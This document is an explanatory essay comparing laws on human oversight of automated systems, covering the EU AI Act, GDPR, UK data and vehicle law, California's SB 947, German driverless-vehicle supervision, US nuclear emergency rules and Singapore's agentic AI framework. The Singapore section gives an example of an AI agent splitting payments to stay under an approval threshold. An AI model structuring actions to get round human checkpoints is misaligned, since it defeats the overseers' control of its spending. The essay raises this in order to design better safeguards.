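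A second check can prevent many mistakes if it is independent of the first. Suppose a system scans 50,000 faces a day and wrongly matches one in 10,000, or five a day. If a single reviewer wrongly confirms a tenth of these matches, she misidentifies about 180 innocent people a year. A second, equally careful reviewer working independently would cut this to about 18. If he can see her decision and accepts half her mistakes, the figure is about 90. Experiments with two-person flight crews suggest that this kind of dependence is a real problem.

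The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Those are the fields in which a false match could lead to arrest or deportation. Other parts of the Act still bar the police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match, so at least one person must be involved. The police can reasonably object that finding a second trained reviewer takes time when they are looking for a kidnapped child, but that would justify an exception for emergencies, not for a whole field of work.

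### Later deadlines and an unfinished standard

Companies were originally due to follow the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, the Omnibus, entered into force six days before that deadline. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as employment and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

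Article 111(2) gives a grace period to systems already on the market by then. A private employer could buy a hiring program in November 2027 and keep using it without meeting Article 14, as long as nobody significantly changes its design. The grace period spares companies from rebuilding old products, but it also gives them a reason to sell early and leave the design unchanged.

Providers also need to be able to tell whether their oversight is adequate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there are no clear standards for when oversight is "effective" or when overseers understand a system's limits well enough, and predicts that the tests will be complex. A European standard could help, because a company that follows a standard the EU has formally recognised is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

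The standard on oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. The contents page of the version from DIN, Germany's standards body, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists three kinds of measure: reviewing results afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. It lists separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for moving to a safe state. Other entries cover reaction time, overloaded staff, tests for automation bias, cases where a person can't technically intervene in real time, and ways to keep reviewers independent in biometric identification.

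These headings match many of the problems that researchers have found, but the standard's value will depend on whether it sets measurable requirements under them. Requiring companies to measure reaction time, for example, would achieve much more than requiring them to "consider" it. DIN says the draft is intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. An employer that buys a finished program may therefore find less in it to follow.

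DIN took comments on the draft oversight standard until 7 October 2026. To speed up their AI standards, Europe's standards bodies decided in 2025 that drafts with a positive result at this stage could skip the final vote. Comments received would then go into the next version of the standard (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). If the bodies use this procedure for the oversight standard, providers will get it sooner, but the first version may contain faults that commenters have already pointed out.

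### One dismissal under three laws

Other laws apply because of how a decision affects a person, whatever technology produced it. For example, software might rate a warehouse worker as too slow when his barcode scanner keeps failing. It recommends dismissing him, and a manager clicks "approve" after ten seconds.

#### The GDPR

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing a job is clearly such an effect. By the reasoning in the SCHUFA credit case, a dismissal can count as automated even when a manager clicks to approve it, if that approval draws strongly on the machine's result.

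If the dismissal is solely automated, the employer needs one of three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the worker, a law authorises it, or the worker has explicitly consented. An employer would struggle to argue that the contract made it necessary to let software decide. Even when the contract or consent exception applies, the worker has the right to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

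#### The UK's 2025 Act

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with the new rules taking effect in February 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. A manager's ten-second click would probably not count as meaningful involvement, although the Act sets no minimum time or list of checks. Ministers can specify by regulation what does and doesn't count.

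British organisations can now take most significant decisions by machine alone, without relying on one of the three exceptions. They must tell the person affected about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or religion.

For the warehouse worker, people now exercise authority mostly after a decision is made. That may be adequate for a refused phone contract, since he can wait a week for a review. It is less adequate for dismissal, because he loses wages while he waits and has to know enough to complain. One advantage of the change is that an employer now gains less from paying someone to click "approve", because an openly automated decision is often lawful anyway.

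#### California's firing law

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision before the employer acts on it. The employer may not use the output if that person cannot corroborate the decision or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 947*.

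The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system, that a human corroborated the output, and whom he can contact. He can ask for a description of his data that the system used.

The check has a weakness because the reviewer may use either the data behind the output or other evidence, such as a witness interview. If she looks only at the scanner's records, she will see the same slow work that misled the software and confirm the mistake. She would discover the broken scanner only if she spoke to the worker or his supervisor. A careful employer should make reviewers use at least one source of evidence that the software didn't have.

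The statute doesn't define "primarily", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out, so courts will probably have to. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system in the decision, the burden of proof is on the employer to show either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This matters because the worker can't see how the manager reached the decision.

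The civil penalty is only $500 per violation. A proper review that took two hours of a $60-an-hour manager's time would cost $120. An employer who expected the state to catch one violation in ten would face an average penalty of $50 for skipping it, though public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees. Workers have no separate right to sue under the law, according to National Law Review, but they may try to enforce it through another Californian statute that lets employees bring claims over labour violations.

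Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would also have covered hiring and promotion, protected independent contractors and required advance notice, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. A delivery driver who is genuinely an independent contractor therefore gets no human check under SB 947 if an app deactivates his account. Unions can also agree to waive the law if their agreement protects workers from algorithmic management in another way.

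### Who may direct a driverless vehicle

Laws on automated vehicles have to specify where the responsible person must be, as well as what that person may do. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 distinguishes vehicles that need someone on board who can drive from those that don't. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

#### The user-in-charge

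In the first kind of vehicle, the person is the user-in-charge, someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it but is not controlling it. While the car drives itself, she generally can't be prosecuted for the way it drives. She is still responsible for matters such as insurance and whether children are wearing seat belts.

If the car asks the person in the driver's seat to take over, it must keep driving safely during a transition period. Once that period ends, she is responsible for the driving, even if she hasn't touched the wheel. The car must also be able to handle her failure to respond safely, for example by stopping. This requirement protects other road users, but the threat of prosecution has no effect on someone who is asleep, so the length of the transition period will matter a great deal.

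Under the Act, a vehicle also doesn't count as driving itself if someone is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A company therefore couldn't get approval for a vehicle that relies on an operator behind the wheel to catch the software's mistakes, as Uber's did in Tempe.

#### The licensed operator

A vehicle with no user-in-charge needs a licensed operator, an organisation responsible for overseeing its journeys and responding to problems such as a breakdown. The operator can do this from a control room. A separate company, usually the maker of the vehicle or its software, is responsible for how the vehicle drives.

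Parliament left many of the operator's detailed duties to regulations. The most useful regulation would set staffing requirements for events like the power cut that overwhelmed Waymo's staff in San Francisco. A passenger in the back of a driverless taxi isn't a user-in-charge and has no duty to take over.

#### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas since 2021. Each needs a technical supervisor, who must be a natural person and can work remotely. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly or steer it. If a parked lorry blocks the lane and the only way past crosses a solid white line, the vehicle can propose crossing it, and the supervisor decides whether to approve the manoeuvre. The supervisor can also deactivate the vehicle at any time, after which it must bring itself to a minimal risk condition.

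German law also requires the vehicle to refuse any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies that would endanger someone, and to go to a minimal risk condition instead. This is sensible because she may be looking at a delayed or incomplete picture. But a false detection could also make the vehicle refuse a safe manoeuvre, leaving it stuck behind the lorry until someone goes out to move it. If the radio link fails, the vehicle must go to a minimal risk condition by itself.

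German law treats remote driving and technical supervision as different activities. Germany began allowing remote driving under a separate regulation in December 2025, and the remote driver has to drive the vehicle continuously. A technical supervisor can't start steering remotely whenever the automation performs poorly.

#### UN Regulation No. 157

The UN rules on automated lane keeping give authority to the driver in the car, who may take over at any time, whether or not the system has signalled her to. The UN has also drafted a broader regulation that covers vehicles without a driver. It relies more on the manufacturer's evidence that the vehicle is safe, since there may be nobody on board to take over.

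### When a reactor operator may break the licence

Most of these laws let people restrain a machine. US nuclear law also lets people exceed the limits that officials have set for them. A reactor's licence contains detailed operating rules, called technical specifications, on matters such as which cooling equipment must be working. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), a regulation dating from 1983, the plant may depart from its licence in an emergency if three conditions hold:

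- The action is reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety.
- No action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent.
- At least a licensed senior operator approves it.

Suppose the rules require a valve to stay shut, but opening it is the only quick way to get water to an overheating reactor core. A senior operator could approve opening it without first calling the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The plant would have to report the departure from the rules to the NRC within an hour.

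This power helps with events the rule-writers never considered. It lets a trained person on the spot decide what to do, but only when the ordinary rules offer no solution, and her employer must explain the decision afterwards. The words "immediately apparent" also protect her if an investigator, after months of work, finds a lawful alternative she could have used.

#### Whether a superior can decide instead

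A senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who can approve a departure from a licence condition or technical specification. NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft notice, explains that the decision passes to more senior people in the company if they are available, and that they don't need an operator's licence or the senior operator's agreement. Some people in the industry had thought the senior operator also had to agree, because a security plan template approved by the NRC required it. The NRC's staff replied that a plant could choose this stricter arrangement but didn't have to.

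The NRC's reading keeps one chain of command, which is useful when the emergency director knows about events elsewhere on the site, but it could give the decision to someone who understands the reactor less well. At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, a company executive in the prime minister's office told the plant manager, Masao Yoshida, to stop pumping seawater into a reactor because the prime minister hadn't approved it. Yoshida pretended to comply and kept pumping. If a plant also required the senior operator's agreement, a distant superior would find it harder to order a dangerous departure, but a disagreement between the two could delay a necessary one.

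#### Plants that don't rely on people

The NRC's new Part 53 offers a separate route for licensing reactors, including designs that are more automated than existing plants. It was in the federal regulations by May 2026 and, according to the copy on CustomsMobile, creates two classes of plant. Operators may have to act to keep an accident under control in an "interaction-dependent-mitigation" plant, but not in a "self-reliant-mitigation" plant.

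A plant qualifies as self-reliant only if it meets its safety criteria without anyone having to act. eCFR's *§ 53.800 Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* also requires that credible human mistakes can't disable the features that protect the plant, and that nobody has to operate equipment by hand when something fails. A designer might achieve this with coolant that circulates by natural convection, which needs no pump and has no switch that an operator could turn off by mistake.

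People still have considerable authority at such a plant. Its staff, called generally licensed reactor operators, must monitor a fuelled reactor continuously. They must be able to start a shutdown immediately "from their location", which need not be a control room. Under eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements*, a generally licensed operator can also approve a departure from the licence in an emergency, but must do so before anyone acts.

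The best reason to keep operators at a plant that doesn't need human action is that engineers can show a design is safe only against the events they have analysed. An operator with a shutdown button gives some protection against events they haven't analysed, and the rule on human error limits the damage she could do by mistake. But if the plant runs for ten years without needing her, she may be badly out of practice.

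Part 53 lets an automated system block some demands, which is something like a veto. A plant may automatically raise or lower its output in response to outside signals, such as demand from the electricity grid, if an operator, an automated control system or an automatic protection system can immediately refuse a demand that would threaten safety. A computer can compare a demand with a safe limit faster than an operator can, and the operator keeps the power to shut the reactor down.

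Part 53 was still in force in the July 2026 text. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposes amending both Part 53 and Part 50, which contains the older emergency power.

### Approval points for AI agents in Singapore

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit what an AI agent can reach and to define checkpoints at which the agent must get human approval. It also gives advice on which actions should need that approval.

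The suggested checkpoints include high-stakes actions, behaviour unusual for that agent, and actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data or making a payment. A user might also set her own, such as any purchase above a certain price. The framework warns about automation bias and recommends training the people who approve actions and checking whether their oversight works.

The law leaves the organisations that deploy agents to decide the approval thresholds, who approves and how long the agent should wait. These details determine whether a checkpoint works. If a company requires approval for payments above $1,000, an agent that makes three payments of $400 to the same supplier will spend $1,200 without approval. The company should also limit the total over a day or a week.

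Waiting for approval can also be unsafe. If an agent that orders oxygen for a clinic requests approval on Friday evening, the patients may not be able to wait until Monday. The clinic could name a second approver for weekends, or authorise routine orders in advance up to a fixed amount. A voluntary framework allows both arrangements, but it doesn't require the clinic to do anything.

### Comparing the rules

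The table gives the general rule in each case. "Legal effect" includes effects that are similarly serious, such as the refusal of a loan.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who holds authority | Which power | When | If that person is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Sector: a listed high-risk use or product | People the deployer assigns | Disregard, override, reverse or stop | While the system is in use | The deployer is in breach, but the system may keep running |
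| AI Act, two-person check | Sector: remote biometric identification | Two trained people | Authorise | Before anyone acts on a match | Nobody may act on it |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Legal effect | A person at the organisation | Decide, or review | Before the decision, or afterwards under an exception | Unlawful unless an exception applies |
| UK data law | Legal effect | A person at the organisation | Review | After the decision, on request | Most decisions can go ahead, with a right to review |
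| California, SB 947 | Legal effect: discipline or dismissal | A human reviewer | Corroborate or reject | Before the decision | The employer may not use the output |
| UK user-in-charge | Exposure | Someone in a position to drive | Take over | On request or by choice | The car must cope safely, for example by stopping |
| UK licensed operator | Exposure | A company, usually from a control room | Oversee and respond | Throughout the journey | The vehicle may not make the journey |
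| German technical supervisor | Exposure | A remote supervisor | Release a manoeuvre or deactivate | On request, or at any time | The vehicle goes to a minimal risk condition |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Exposure | The driver | Take over | On request or by choice | The car stops |
| 10 CFR 50.54(x) | Exposure: an emergency threatening the public | A senior operator or a superior | Depart from the licence | Before the emergency action | The licence limits still apply |
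| Part 53, self-reliant plants | Exposure | A generally licensed operator | Shut down, or depart from the licence | At any time, or in an emergency | The design must keep the plant safe, but the company is in breach |
| Singapore's framework | Risk of the action, in any sector | A person the deployer names | Authorise | At a checkpoint | The deployer decides |

The vehicle rules are based on exposure but mostly don't vary with how many people are exposed. A German robotaxi needs a technical supervisor whether it is on an empty street at 4 a.m. or outside a school at 3 p.m. This makes the rule easy to enforce, because nobody has to count pedestrians. The emergency power for reactors depends more on the situation, because the operator gains it only when the public is in danger.

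The AI Act's sector list is easy to apply, but it doesn't always reflect how much harm a system could do. A program that sorts applications for a weekend job is generally classed as high-risk, while one that decides which customers get the last seats on an evacuation flight may not be, if an airline runs it as ordinary booking software. Rules based on a decision's legal effect would be more likely to cover the second program, whatever its industry.

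None of the rules in the table is based mainly on people's dependence on a system. Other laws touch on dependence, such as the European duty to warn of interruptions in the supply of medical devices and China's notice requirement for AI companions, but they don't give anyone the power to keep the service running. For example, if the drone company lost its permission to fly, several officials could ground its fleet, but none of the laws compared here would authorize the clinic's doctor to keep even one drone flying.
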